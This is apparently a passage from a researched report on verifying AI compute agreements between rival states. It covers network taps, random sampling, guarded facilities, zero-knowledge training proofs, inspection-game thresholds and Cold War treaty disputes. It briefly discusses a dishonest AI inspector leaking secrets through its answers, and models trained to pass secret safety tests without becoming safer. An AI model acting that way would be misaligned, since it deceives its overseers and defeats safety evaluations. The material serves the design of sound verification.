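Repairs make inspection harder because chips fail often, as they did when Meta trained Llama 3, and an inspector would have to watch each replacement to check that no one changed anything else. Inspectors might have to live near the site, as US inspectors did at Votkinsk, and Harack and colleagues leave open how much the inspectors' presence would slow the work.

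### Step 2: Devices on the network record traffic

Requests reach each group of chips through an optical fibre, and the answers leave the same way. A splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, copies the light to a network tap. The tap divides the traffic into segments, computes a hash commitment for each one and sends these commitments to the verifier, while the prover keeps the traffic. A hash commitment might be 256 bits long whether it covers a short question or an entire book, and changing one letter of the original would produce a completely different commitment.

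The verifier cannot read the strings, but they stop the prover from changing the record later. The prover gets a copy of everything the tap sends, so it can recompute the strings and check that the tap sent nothing else. To stop the tap from hiding a message in the timing or the light, Cankaya adds a relay that belongs to the prover and sends the strings on at its own pace. The verifier receives a copy of what the relay sends and can check that the relay left nothing out.

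Cankaya wants the tap's functions built into its circuits so that there is no software for an attacker to alter. Simpler traffic recording is already common. Deutsche Börse, for instance, used 60 devices to copy and timestamp traffic at its Frankfurt exchange.

### Step 3: The prover declares its workloads

Next, the prover writes a list explaining the traffic. For example, it might label hash commitments 5,001 to 5,400 as covering a user's request and the answer from an approved model. The verifier sees only these labels. A private version of the list contains the details needed to repeat the calculation, such as the exact model, the software version and the number of requests the chips handled together.

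The verifier has no reason to believe the list yet, but the list commits the prover to a specific explanation for every segment, and the prover can't alter the traffic to match. Like the host in a New START inspection, the prover has to give its explanations before it knows which ones the verifier will check.

### Step 4: The verifier picks some at random

Repeating every calculation would take about as much computing as the original work, so the verifier checks a random sample. If a fraction *f* of the segments is false, one random check misses them with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* independent checks all miss with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. Therefore:

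*chance of finding at least one false segment = 1 − (1 − f)^n*

| Random checks (*n*) | 1% of segments false | 0.1% false | 0.01% false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 26% |

The total number of segments does not appear in the formula. If 1 per cent of them are false, 300 checks have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one, whether the data centre handled a million segments or ten billion. If a fraction *f* are false, the verifier needs about 3/*f* checks for a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

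However, a violation of a given size makes up a smaller fraction of a larger total. A hundred false segments are 1 per cent of 10,000 but only 0.01 per cent of a million, and 300 checks would then have a 3 per cent chance of finding one. If the violation continued for 90 days, a verifier making 300 checks a day would make 27,000 checks and have a 93 per cent chance of catching it. The verifier can also recheck old records with better software for as long as the prover has to keep them, so a cheat would have to fool future methods of analysis as well as current ones.

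### Step 5: A jointly guarded facility repeats the calculations

The prover must now reveal the traffic behind the chosen segments, but only to machines in a guarded facility. The machines first check that the traffic matches the hash commitments from step 2. They then run the declared model on the recorded request and compare the result with the recorded answer. A match gives the verifier good evidence that the declared model produced that answer. Finally, the machines check whether the model is on the approved list.

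It is hard to decide whose machines these should be, because the verifier would not trust the prover's computers, and the prover would not let the verifier's computers near its models without strict controls. Harack and colleagues propose that the parties jointly build, maintain and guard a data centre on neutral territory, where neither could read the other's data.

Cankaya would instead put the facility inside the prover's own data centre, so that the secrets never leave the site, even in encrypted form. The facility would contain three small clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All three would receive the same data and do the same work. Because even a government's own specialists can vouch only for fairly simple chips, each cluster would run the heavy calculation on ordinary AI chips and compare the results on a simpler trusted device. The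 AI chips would not receive the prover's declared answer, so a sabotaged chip could not simply return it.

Cankaya's arrangement protects the data better in transit, but a state with 40 data centres would need 40 facilities, and secrets might leak from any of them. A neutral site is easier to guard, and a state that left the agreement could not seize it as easily as a site on its own soil. Harack and colleagues suggest using several neutral sites in different countries, so that if a check is disputed, another site could repeat it. The parties would also have to agree on how soon to run the checks. The prover would usually prefer a delay, because its secrets lose value with time, while the verifier would want to catch violations early.

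### Step 6: Only the result leaves

In Cankaya's design, a result leaves the facility only if all three clusters agree on it. If every segment passes, the result can be a single "yes". Otherwise, it can identify the hash commitments of the suspicious segments without revealing their contents. The prover sees the same message as the verifier. In Harack and colleagues' version, the facility then deletes the prover's data in a way that both sides can confirm.

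A check can fail in several ways, not all of which point to cheating. A prover that cannot produce traffic to match a hash commitment has failed outright. If the repeated calculation gives a different answer, the declaration may be false or the equipment may have malfunctioned. If the clusters disagree with one another, no result is released and the parties have to investigate. A dishonest verifier could make its own cluster disagree on purpose to send a signal. Cankaya would therefore limit how many faults the parties tolerate.

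For a newly trained model, Harack and colleagues describe a stricter option. The machines would encrypt the finished model with two keys, one from each side, and the prover could not use it until the verifier released its key. This would give the prover a strong reason to clear up any doubts quickly. But the verifier could also hold an expensive model hostage, so a state might accept this only if its rival's models were locked in the same way.

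### What has to be true for this to work

The procedure works only if the record is complete. Random checks cannot select traffic that went around the taps or work done in an undeclared data centre, so the parties would still need compute accounting and a search for hidden sites. Cankaya does not expect to block every hidden signal even within a declared building, and aims instead to keep secret communication with the prover's chips below a few kilobits a second, which is too little for undeclared AI work on a useful scale. But even a few bits of secret communication could matter inside the guarded facility, where the verifier's machines handle the prover's secrets.

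The repeated calculation also has to give the same result as the original, which AI chips do not guarantee. Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the total. In a common number format with about seven significant digits, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. An AI chip adds thousands of numbers at a time, and the order can depend on how many requests it is handling together. Cankaya proposes that the prover record the few facts that determine the order, so that software in the facility can add the numbers in the same order.

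If one honest segment in 1,000 failed to match, 300 checks would produce at least one false alarm 26 per cent of the time. The verifier could accept near matches, but small deviations could then go undetected.

Even an exact match shows only which calculation took place. It is easy to check whether a model is on a list, but deciding whether an answer helped someone plan a cyberattack takes judgement, and software will get some cases wrong. If the software recognises only half of the forbidden segments it examines, the chance of catching a 1 per cent violation with 300 checks falls from 95 to 78 per cent.

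The scheme by Harack and colleagues also has trouble with models that use outside tools. A model that searches the web exchanges information with uninspected computers, and the researchers warn that the resulting problems may have no solution. This gap is serious because many models now rely on such tools.

Armed forces may refuse the first step because they want to keep the locations of their computers secret. Harack and colleagues suggest that they use small data centres in shipping containers. Inspectors would examine and seal a container, and the prover could then move it to a secret location while its sensors continued to report. If the reports stopped, the prover would have to bring the container back for inspection. The sensor readings might reveal the location, though, and the researchers do not claim to have a complete remedy.

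### Checking the verifier's tests

Some agreements would require tests of how a model behaves, and the verifier would want to keep its test questions secret. A developer that knew them could train its model to pass without making it any safer. But the prover would then have to let a rival government's program process its most valuable data without seeing the questions. A dishonest program could pass or fail the model according to some detail of its weights, so each result would reveal a little about the weights to the verifier. Harack and colleagues call this the "who watches the watchers" problem.

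Harack and colleagues propose that both sides read and approve the program's code before it runs. The facility would then have to show that it ran only this code, while keeping the questions and the model hidden. They also recommend publishing the equipment and software designs and paying outsiders who find flaws in them, because even a great power's specialists could miss something. They accept that "meta-evaluations", which could test whether the verifier's secret questions measure what the verifier claims, may never be perfect.

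Cankaya expects that rules about what people may use AI for will require inspector programs that are themselves AI models. The prover can read the code that runs such a model, but it cannot tell from the model's billions of weights how the model will behave. The prover can still restrict the model's answers. In *Agentic Witnessing*, a proposal Cankaya cites, an AI model reads private files and may reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

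An answer chosen from four options conveys at most two bits. A dishonest inspector that gave 300 answers a day could leak 600 bits, so a page of text (roughly 16,000 bits) would take about four weeks. If only one overall answer left the facility each day, the same page would take more than 20 years. Limiting the output may therefore protect the prover better than trying to prove that the inspector is honest.

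A human assessor could judge a doubtful case better than most software, but would also remember any secrets in the files. Harack and colleagues suggest that people could step in when the automatic checks raise an alarm. The parties would have to agree in advance on what those people could see, or they would have to negotiate access after every false alarm.

### Whom each side has to trust

The procedure relies mainly on external devices and guarded machines, but there are other ways to obtain the evidence. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary. The researchers come from the United States, Europe and China, which may make their terms easier for negotiators on both sides to adopt. Whistleblowers and interviews fit most naturally under oversight, cryptographic proofs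 of training under proof, and chips and network taps under infrastructure. The six steps combine inspectors, hash commitments and recording devices, so they draw on all three categories.

| Source of evidence | What the verifier must trust | What the prover must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | The chip maker, and the chip's resistance to an owner who tampers with it | The chip maker not to have given the verifier secret access |
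| External devices such as network taps | Whoever built, checked and guards them | The same people, unless it can check everything the devices send |
| Cryptographic proofs of training | The mathematics, and an independent record of what the machines did | The mathematics, and its own software |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | People to know about a violation and report it truthfully | People to reveal violations and nothing else |

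Remote attestation allows a chip to identify the software it runs. The manufacturer puts a secret digital key inside the chip, and the chip uses it to sign a statement about the software. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature remotely. Confidential computing adds encryption, so that the machine's owner cannot read the data it processes. In one of the two versions that Harack and colleagues describe, chips with these features replace the network recorders in step 2.

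Companies can already buy such chips. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips can support this kind of checking for less sensitive calculations on a limited scale. But Nvidia did not design the Hopper version to resist sophisticated physical attacks, and a state that owns the chip can spend years trying to break into it. A Chinese verifier would also have to trust an American company, and an American verifier would have the same problem with Huawei's chips. Examining the most advanced chips thoroughly enough to rule out sabotage would destroy them, and the chips left in use might differ from the ones examined.

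Baker and colleagues think that features inside chips could eventually leave the smallest margins of error. Harack and colleagues see more promise in external devices for the near future, because rivals could build them together from older, simpler chips. Cankaya goes further and removes the need for any digital chip that both rivals trust. Each side relies on its own devices and compares their output with the other's. Both sides have to accept only simple physical parts, such as fibre splitters, which they can examine under a microscope. Cankaya's approach seems the better starting point between the United States and China, because nuclear researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both rivals could trust and have succeeded only with very simple chips.

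Evidence can also come from people. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), whistleblower programmes have already exposed misconduct in sensitive industries. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists whistleblower protection as a separate category alongside software and hardware. Harack and colleagues imagine a programme in which selected employees regularly travel to a neutral place and each answer a single yes-or-no question. The organisers would report only the combined answers, so nobody could tell who had reported a problem.

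But the prover could still choose loyal employees or hide the violation from them, and a careless answer in an interview might reveal a secret unrelated to the agreement. Harack and colleagues therefore expect whistleblowers to be useful for monitoring academic research in open societies but not military projects.

Using several methods at once makes cheating harder. In one example, a cheat has a 20 per cent chance of escaping detection by one method and a 5 per cent chance with another, so if the methods are independent, it has only a 1 per cent chance of escaping both. That chance would be higher if the methods shared a flaw, for instance if the same guards protected the equipment for both. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, Amodo, a design company that develops verification tools, recommends that states combine them with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits.

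### Proving a training run with mathematics

Cryptographic proofs could make the guarded facility unnecessary. The prover would send a zero-knowledge proof that its training run followed the declared procedure, so the verifier's machines would never handle the prover's data. The main objection is cost. Baker and colleagues reported an estimate that such proofs would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000, which would bring a $100 million run to about $50 trillion.

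Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026), argue that this cost comes from the way earlier systems worked. Those systems could not handle the rounded arithmetic of AI chips, so they proved a whole-number approximation of it, and they had to prove every operation. The new design would prove the chips' actual arithmetic, but only a random sample of it:

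1. Before training, the prover publishes a hash commitment that covers the model's design, its starting weights and the training data.
2. During training, the prover's machines compute hash commitments for selected intermediate results at every step, while network taps record the traffic between machines.
3. The verifier selects a training step. The prover loads the weights it saved at that point and repeats the step on its own chips.
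4. The prover produces a zero-knowledge proof that the repeated results match the hash commitments, and that a random sample of the calculations is correct.

Most of the reduction in computation comes from sampling. Multiplying two tables of 10,000 by 10,000 numbers takes a trillion multiplications, but checking one entry in the result takes only 10,000. The formula from step 4 of the main procedure applies here too. Checking 300 entries would probably reveal an error if 1 per cent of the entries were wrong, but not if only a handful were.

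Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that, for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, the extra work during training would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run. Most of this would come from making the chips' results exactly repeatable. That part of the estimate is based on measurements of a much smaller model on eight H100s, where the overhead was 1.6 to 8.2 per cent. The prover would also have to save the weights at every step. A hundred steps would fill 81 terabytes, which is modest for a large data centre.

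These figures suggest that a developer could keep suitable records without slowing its training much. They leave out the work of generating the proofs, so they do not show that the total is 500,000 times lower than the older estimate. The verifier would also still have to trust some equipment, because without an independent network tap, a prover could publish consistent hash commitments for a training run that never happened.

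The proposal covers only the first and largest stage of training, in one data centre, for models that use all their weights on every piece of text. Many leading models use only some of their weights at a time, and developers then train them further with reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for good answers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues treat both as later extensions. They estimate that a proof of concept would take about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for new chips designed for verification.

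Proofs are closer to practical use for checking a model's answers. The zkLLM system took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. Cankaya calculates that, in a fleet of 200,000 chips, 100 chips dedicated to proofs could produce about 11,000 a day. If all the proofs succeeded, the verifier could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of that day's requests had broken the rule. A model 100 times larger would need ten times as many chips for the same assurance, if proving time kept growing as it has in tests so far.

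In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong writes that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. That is true of single calculations on fairly small models, but researchers have not yet done it for the whole training run of a leading model.

### What researchers have built

By mid-2026, most parts of the procedure existed in some form, but researchers had designed or tested many of them for easier conditions than a treaty between rivals would involve. The table draws mainly on the accounts by Cankaya and by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues.

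| Part | Built or measured | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Network taps | Commercial taps at stock exchanges and telecoms companies | A tested version that two rival states could accept |
| Filters that remove hidden signals from traffic | A prototype on a programmable switch | A version with its functions fixed in its circuits |
| Exact repetition of a model's calculations | Software that does this for a model with 4 billion weights | A fast version |
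| AI inspectors | A demonstration that told training from inference by power and memory use | Resistance to deliberate deception |
| Confidential computing | Chips on sale | Protection against a state that has the chip in its hands |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | A single pass, or one fine-tuning step, for models with 13 billion weights | A proof of a full training run |
| Jointly guarded facility | Information barriers for nuclear warheads, as a precedent | The facility itself |

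Cankaya does not yet know how the parties could securely install and power the taps and the guarded facility, or what share of a data centre's traffic comes from AI work, which affects the cost of the taps. The target is for the whole system to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. Cankaya asks experts to point out mistakes in the draft.

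The field is growing, and over 100 researchers and engineers met at the *AViD Workshop 2026* in May to discuss confidential computing, zero-knowledge proofs, repeated calculations and sensors. But Shih and colleagues concluded in late November that the mechanisms varied in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept would take more research and testing.

Harack and colleagues think a focused effort could design, build and install external devices in as little as several months. But they also advise states to assume that any system has security flaws unless experts have scrutinised it intensely for years or even decades. If both judgements are right, a state might have working equipment long before it was willing to rely on it. A commenter on *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, the version of Cankaya's draft on the forum LessWrong, suggests starting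 with inference and auditing finished models until researchers know how to verify training. Under that plan, states could gain experience with the simpler checks, but a cap on training compute would have to wait.

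## From evidence to a finding of compliance

A verifier always has some doubt left, however good its evidence. Harack and colleagues note that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable, because perfect certainty was never practical. They imagine a flawless system that covers 80 per cent of a state's AI chips, and say that how much the other 20 per cent should worry the verifier depends on why the states made the agreement. The parties therefore have to settle how much doubt they can accept and who decides, since the bodies that make findings range from a single rival government to a board of 35 states.

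### The American standard

In the last years of the Cold War, American officials aimed for "effective verification". A week after the INF Treaty was signed in December 1987, Paul Nitze, President Reagan's special adviser on arms control, said verification was effective if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond. His speech is in a declassified CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988).

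Nitze admitted that the Soviet Union might still hide a missile somewhere. Only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, would offer any hope of ruling that out, and Washington did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same right in the United States. But he argued that hidden missiles would be of little use, because the Soviet Union could not test them, train troops to fire them or maintain bases for them without American intelligence noticing. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, told the Senate much the same. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reports his view that the Soviets could hide several weapons but not "an effective military force".

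Small violations can still add up, or a state can use them to test how the other side reacts. In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker added a second requirement, that verification should also detect "patterns of marginal violations" that pose no immediate risk (quoted in Hafemeister 2005, *Presidential Report to the Congress*).

Critics wanted something much closer to certainty. Senator Jesse Helms expected the Soviets to cheat on a massive scale. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that verification had failed to deter Soviet violations, and that many of these, including missile-tracking radar, had mattered militarily. Hafemeister, a physicist who worked for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, agrees that a large radar at Krasnoyarsk clearly broke the treaty on missile defences, but says it would have done little to help shoot down American missiles. The two sides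 disagreed less about what the Soviets had built than about how much it mattered.

They also differed about how many missiles there were to find. The Soviet Union declared about 650 SS-20s and later destroyed 654. A New York City Tribune article in the CIA file reports, citing unnamed sources, that in early 1988 the defence secretary asked the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency to lower his estimate of the SS-20 force. The treaty would eliminate the whole force if the Soviet declaration was right, but some missiles would stay hidden if the agency's higher estimate was right. A senator's view of whether the inspections were effective could therefore depend on which number he or she believed.

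Nitze's argument about hidden missiles applies poorly to AI models. A missile needs crews, bases and test flights, but a finished model works as soon as someone loads its weights onto suitable chips. Running many copies would take many chips, which a verifier might notice, but a few copies could be enough to design a weapon or attack a network. An AI verifier would therefore usually have to detect the violation while the state was still training the model.

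### How likely detection has to be

"Effective" does not specify a probability of detection. One way to choose it is to work out what probability would deter the prover. As with the covert adversary, a state that forfeits its gain *G* and incurs a penalty *L* when caught can no longer expect to profit from cheating once the probability of detection reaches *G*/(*G* + *L*).

| Gain from undetected cheating, compared with the penalty | Detection probability at which cheating stops paying |
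|---|---|
| One quarter | 20% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 4 times | 80% |
| 19 times | 95% |
| 99 times | 99% |

A government that thinks AI leadership will be decisive belongs near the bottom of the table. If the first state to build a certain system could permanently dominate all the others, the harm from sanctions or a renewed arms race would be small compared with the gain from cheating, and the required probability of detection would approach 100 per cent. That requirement depends on how much the prover believes the lead is worth, which the verifier can only guess. A verifier that assumes the worst will demand a level of detection that no existing system can provide.

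The parties can also change the gain and the penalty. If the other side could catch up within months of discovering the violation, the lead would be worth less. Reducing *G* from four times *L* to twice *L* lowers the threshold from 80 to 67 per cent and may be easier than improving the inspections.

Game theorists call this kind of problem an inspection game. The mathematician Melvin Dresher analysed one for arms control at the RAND Corporation in 1962. In a simple version, an inspection costs the verifier *c* and finds any violation in time to prevent the harm, while a missed violation does the verifier harm worth *D*. Compared with complying, the state gains *G* if it cheats undetected and loses *L* if it is caught. If the state always complied, the verifier would save money by not inspecting, but if the verifier never inspected, the state would cheat. In equilibrium, both therefore act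 at random. The verifier inspects with probability *G*/(*G* + *L*), which makes cheating and complying equally attractive to the state. The state cheats with probability *c*/*D*, which makes the verifier's expected loss the same whether or not it inspects. If an inspection costs 1 and a missed violation does harm worth 50, the state cheats 2 per cent of the time.

In this version, a heavier penalty lets the verifier inspect less often but does not reduce cheating, because the rate of cheating depends only on the verifier's costs. In the 1960s, the Israeli mathematician Michael Maschler found that the verifier does better if it can bind itself in advance. If it announces that it will inspect slightly more often than the threshold, and cannot back out to save money, the state does best by always complying. An AI agreement could bind the verifier by requiring, and not only permitting, a minimum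 number of inspections.

Real inspections sometimes miss violations. If each inspection has a 90 per cent chance of finding a violation, even constant inspection deters only a state whose gain from violating is less than nine times the penalty.

### What an alarm means

Making a test more sensitive usually makes it raise more false alarms. Suppose a state has a 5 per cent chance of violating an agreement in a given year. The verifier's tests detect 90 per cent of violations but also raise an alarm in 10 per cent of the years when the state is complying. In 1,000 such years, the state would violate the agreement in 50, and the tests would detect 45 of those violations. In the other 950 years, they would raise 95 false alarms. Of the 140 alarms, 45 would be real, so an alarm means a 32 per cent chance of a violation.

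If the tests gave false alarms in only 1 per cent of compliant years, the figure would rise to 83 per cent. Tests that caught every violation but still gave false alarms in 10 per cent of compliant years would raise it only to 34 per cent.

False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a state that might be punished even if it complies has less to lose by cheating. If *a* is the chance that the other parties wrongly punish a compliant state, the threshold rises to (*G* + *aL*)/(*G* + *L*). With a gain four times the penalty, a 10 per cent false-alarm rate raises the threshold from 80 to 82 per cent, and a 50 per cent rate raises it to 90 per cent.

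The obvious remedy is to test again before accusing anyone. If a second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first's, a second alarm raises the probability that a violation occurred from 32 to 81 per cent. Independent errors are hard to achieve, though, as the United States found when it accused the Soviet Union of breaking the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons.

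American analysts estimated the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves. They had calibrated their method in Nevada, but the rock under the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk carries the waves better, so an explosion there looks bigger than it is. The official correction for this was much too small, and more seismic readings would only have repeated the error. Hafemeister, the State Department's technical lead on nuclear testing in 1987, recalls that the government's agencies split three to three. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the defence secretary's office and the arms control agency believed that the Soviets had probably broken the limit on test size, while the State Department, the Energy Department and the CIA did not. Reagan broke the tie and announced a "likely" violation.

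In 1988 American scientists went to Semipalatinsk and measured an explosion with CORRTEX, a cable buried close to the blast that the shock wave crushes as it spreads. The results supported the larger correction, and in 1990 President George H. W. Bush withdrew the accusation. Hafemeister believes that officials had politicised the finding to resist Soviet calls for a complete test ban. He was on the side that turned out to be right, so he may judge the other side's motives harshly, but the even split shows how little the evidence had settled. To correct its finding, the United States, as verifier, needed a different kind of measurement, which it could make only with the help of the Soviet Union, the prover.

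### The 9M729 missile

The dispute that preceded the INF Treaty's end concerned a Russian cruise missile, the 9M729. The Obama administration suspected that the missile's range exceeded 500 kilometres, the lower limit of the treaty's ban, and raised the matter with Russia in 2013. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) records that the State Department published a finding of violation in 2014 and repeated it in each of the next four years.

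For the first three years, the public reports did not name the missile. Russia denied any violation and complained that it had received no evidence. In October 2016 the United States called a meeting of the Special Verification Commission, the body the treaty had set up for such disputes. The commission had settled smaller disputes before. In 1990, for example, the Soviets stopped the X-ray scanning of missiles at Votkinsk for ten days because they objected to American procedures, and resumed it after the Americans changed those procedures. But the commission could not order an inspection, and the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001.

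Late in 2017 the United States released the missile's Russian name, 9M729. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed but said its range was within the limit. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, explained the US reasoning. The treaty allowed a state to test a longer-range missile from a fixed ground launcher if it intended to deploy the missile at sea or on aircraft. According to Coats, Russia had flown the 9M729 well over 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometres from a mobile one. Each test might have looked legal alone, but together they gave Russia a mobile ground-launched missile with a forbidden range. Coats did not publish the tracking data, images or other intelligence behind this account.

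On 4 December 2018 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance. At talks in Geneva in January, Russia offered to show the 9M729 missile, but the United States wanted Russia to destroy the missiles and their launchers under verification. Russia held the display anyway, on 23 January 2019, at a military exhibition park near Moscow. Officers showed foreign attachés and journalists a launcher and a canister for the missile, with a chart of its specifications. The commander of Russia's missile troops, Mikhail Matveyevsky, said the 9M729 could fly at most 480 kilometres, 10 less than the older 9M728. He said the new canister was 53 centimetres longer because the missile had a more powerful warhead and better guidance. The United States and several of its main allies did not attend.

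American officials said that nobody could establish a missile's range from a static display. In early February the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal. Both countries suspended their obligations, and the treaty ended on 2 August.

Russia had chosen the canister, the setting and the figures on the chart. It could have staged the same display just as easily whether or not it was breaking the treaty, so the display gave sceptics no reason to change their estimate of whether it was complying. Under New START, by contrast, the host stated the number of warheads on every missile, and the inspectors then picked a missile to open. A comparable test of the 9M729 would have let American inspectors choose missiles from a deployed unit and measure their fuel tanks and engines.

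Even that might not have satisfied Washington. The Congressional Research Service reports that the United States held that the missile met the treaty's definition of a banned type, which made every missile of that type illegal. A missile with a smaller fuel tank would not have undone the earlier test flights. To dispute the American finding effectively, Russia would have had to open the records of those flights.

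The United States had good reason to keep its data secret, because publishing it would have shown Russia how to hide the next test, but the secrecy made its case less persuasive. It shared more with its allies in private, and in December 2018 the NATO foreign ministers endorsed the finding. The Dutch government said that its own intelligence confirmed it. Countries without such access had to trust the United States, whose intelligence had been wrong about Iraq 16 years earlier. Russia, in turn, claimed that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could also fire banned cruise missiles. The United States denied this but did not convince Russia.

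The United States no longer had a right to inspect. Such a right can make secret intelligence more useful, because the verifier can ask to inspect the place a tip points to without revealing the tip, then base any accusation on what the inspectors find.

More openness could have shown more governments which side was cheating, but it might still not have saved the treaty, because it would not have made either party want the treaty again. The United States also disliked the treaty because it did not bind China. Anderson and Nelson (2019) argue that the treaty had been very successful in its time but could not adapt to later changes in how both countries saw these missiles.

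### Refusals and ambiguous workloads

The verifier of an AI agreement will sometimes get no evidence because the state refuses access. If the penalty for refusing is smaller than the penalty for a proven violation, a cheating state will refuse inspection. Suppose a violation is worth 1 to the state and the penalty for a proven one is 4, so that a 20 per cent chance of detection would deter it. If the state can refuse inspection and accept a penalty of only 1, the chance of detection needed to deter it rises to 50 per cent. The penalty for refusal therefore has to be about as large as the penalty for the violation it might conceal.

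A rule that counts any refusal as a violation is harsh on a compliant state with a military secret in the building. An agreement could give the host a fixed period, perhaps 48 hours, to answer the inspectors' question in another way, for instance by opening half the cabinets at random or bringing in inspectors from a third country. A refusal would count as a violation only if the host offered nothing adequate in that time. Honest states would then refuse outright much less often, so an outright refusal would be stronger evidence of a violation. To avoid a new dispute, the parties would need to agree beforehand on who judges whether an offer is adequate.

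More often, the verifier will get evidence it cannot interpret. AI chips can also simulate the weather or the flow of air over a wing, and such a job may not match any pattern the verifier's software recognizes. Baker and colleagues suggest that the prover could move such work to other kinds of chips, or that the two sides could develop a separate check for it. If the work isn't secret, inspectors could look at it. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify, because a model in training spends much of its time producing answers, as it does when it serves users.

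When a finding remains ambiguous, Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier escalate in steps. It would first ask for clarification, then examine the suspicious site more intensively, for example by sampling more of its workloads. Next, it might let tests reveal more information, or let people see records that only machines had been allowed to read. In an emergency, it could demand that the prover switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. The shutdown would stop a violation on declared chips, at a high economic cost, but would not stop one on hidden chips.

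Baker and colleagues also propose partial penalties for unresolved cases, so that a state cannot commit a large violation through a series of doubtful ones. If ten alarms are independent and each has a 32 per cent chance of being real, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one is. But ten alarms from the same faulty meter provide no more evidence than one, and an honest state would object strongly to a penalty based on them.

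### Definitions that age

Panda and McKeon call definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)". In AI agreements they will also go out of date. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, then two years after signing, a training run of 10^25 operations could produce a model that would originally have taken 9 × 10^25. A verifier checking a cap on training compute would have to find a state in compliance even if that state had built the kind of model the cap was supposed to prevent.

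Daley adds that models can gain new abilities without a new training run, by doing more computation when they answer a question. He considers a training compute threshold a workable warning indicator for now, but not a permanent measure of what a model can do.

The parties could lower the cap every year, or let a technical commission revise it. Either would keep the rule closer to its purpose but make it harder to verify, since a state needs fewer hidden chips to exceed a lower cap. A fixed schedule might also lower the cap too much or too little, because nobody can predict algorithmic progress reliably. A commission could respond to progress as it occurred, but states would have to accept obligations they had not negotiated. They could limit that risk by agreeing in advance on how far the commission could move the cap in a year.

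### Faster than a training run

Nitze's standard required detection in time to respond. For a forbidden training run, that probably means before the run ends. Daley writes that a regime gives no warning if it discovers the run after the state has trained and copied the model.

Harack and colleagues distinguish four moments that may be far apart in time: when the prover applies the rule, when it gives the verifier a hash commitment to what it did, when the verifier checks the claim, and when enforcement follows. Delay at any point reduces the chance of detecting a violation in time to act on it. Suppose a forbidden run takes 90 days and the verifier has an independent 2 per cent chance of noticing it each day. The verifier then has an 84 per cent chance of noticing the run before it ends. But if the parties need 60 days to get from the first alarm to a decision, only an alarm in the first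 30 days comes soon enough, and the chance of stopping the run is 45 per cent. If the gain is four times the penalty, an 84 per cent chance would be enough to deter a cheat, but a 45 per cent chance would not.

Sixty days would be fast by the standards of existing treaties. The United States gave notice of withdrawal more than five years after its first complaint about the 9M729. Daley therefore wants checks throughout training, a rapid procedure for challenges, and escalating consequences, such as extra inspections or suspended market access. The parties could also agree that certain alarms pause a run automatically while they argue. This would protect the verifier from delay but make false alarms expensive for an honest developer. With the first set of error rates above, about two in three pauses would interrupt a compliant run.

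Harack and colleagues propose storing the finished model under two keys. Verifiers would then have less need to reach a finding quickly, because a finding made after the training run could still keep the prover from benefiting. This works only for declared runs, because a model trained on hidden chips would have no second key.

### How much certainty to demand

The verifier must consider its own payoffs as well as what would deter the prover. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the US and China. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, adds the condition that each side must be confident enough that the other is also constrained.

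The prisoner's dilemma gives an idea of how confident a state must be that the other side is complying. In the earlier example, a state gets 3 if both sides hold back, 1 if both race, and 0 if it holds back while the other races. If the other side will cheat undetected with probability *q*, holding back is worth 3(1 − *q*). That is better than the 1 from a race as long as *q* is below two thirds, so the state can accept a great deal of doubt. But if being left behind would be a disaster, with a payoff of −17 instead of 0, the state can accept only a 10 per cent chance of undetected cheating. At −197 it can accept only 1 per cent, so a government that imagines a bad enough outcome can make any remaining doubt look unacceptable.

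Panda and McKeon warn against this kind of reasoning. They observe that the greater the possible consequences of a technology, the harder governments find it to ignore the worst case. American planners, for example, never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. Uncertainty about a rival's capabilities then encourages expensive reactions, which good verification should make less necessary. A government that rejects an imperfect agreement because it fears the worst case will know less about its rival than if it had signed, and will have more reason to plan for the worst.

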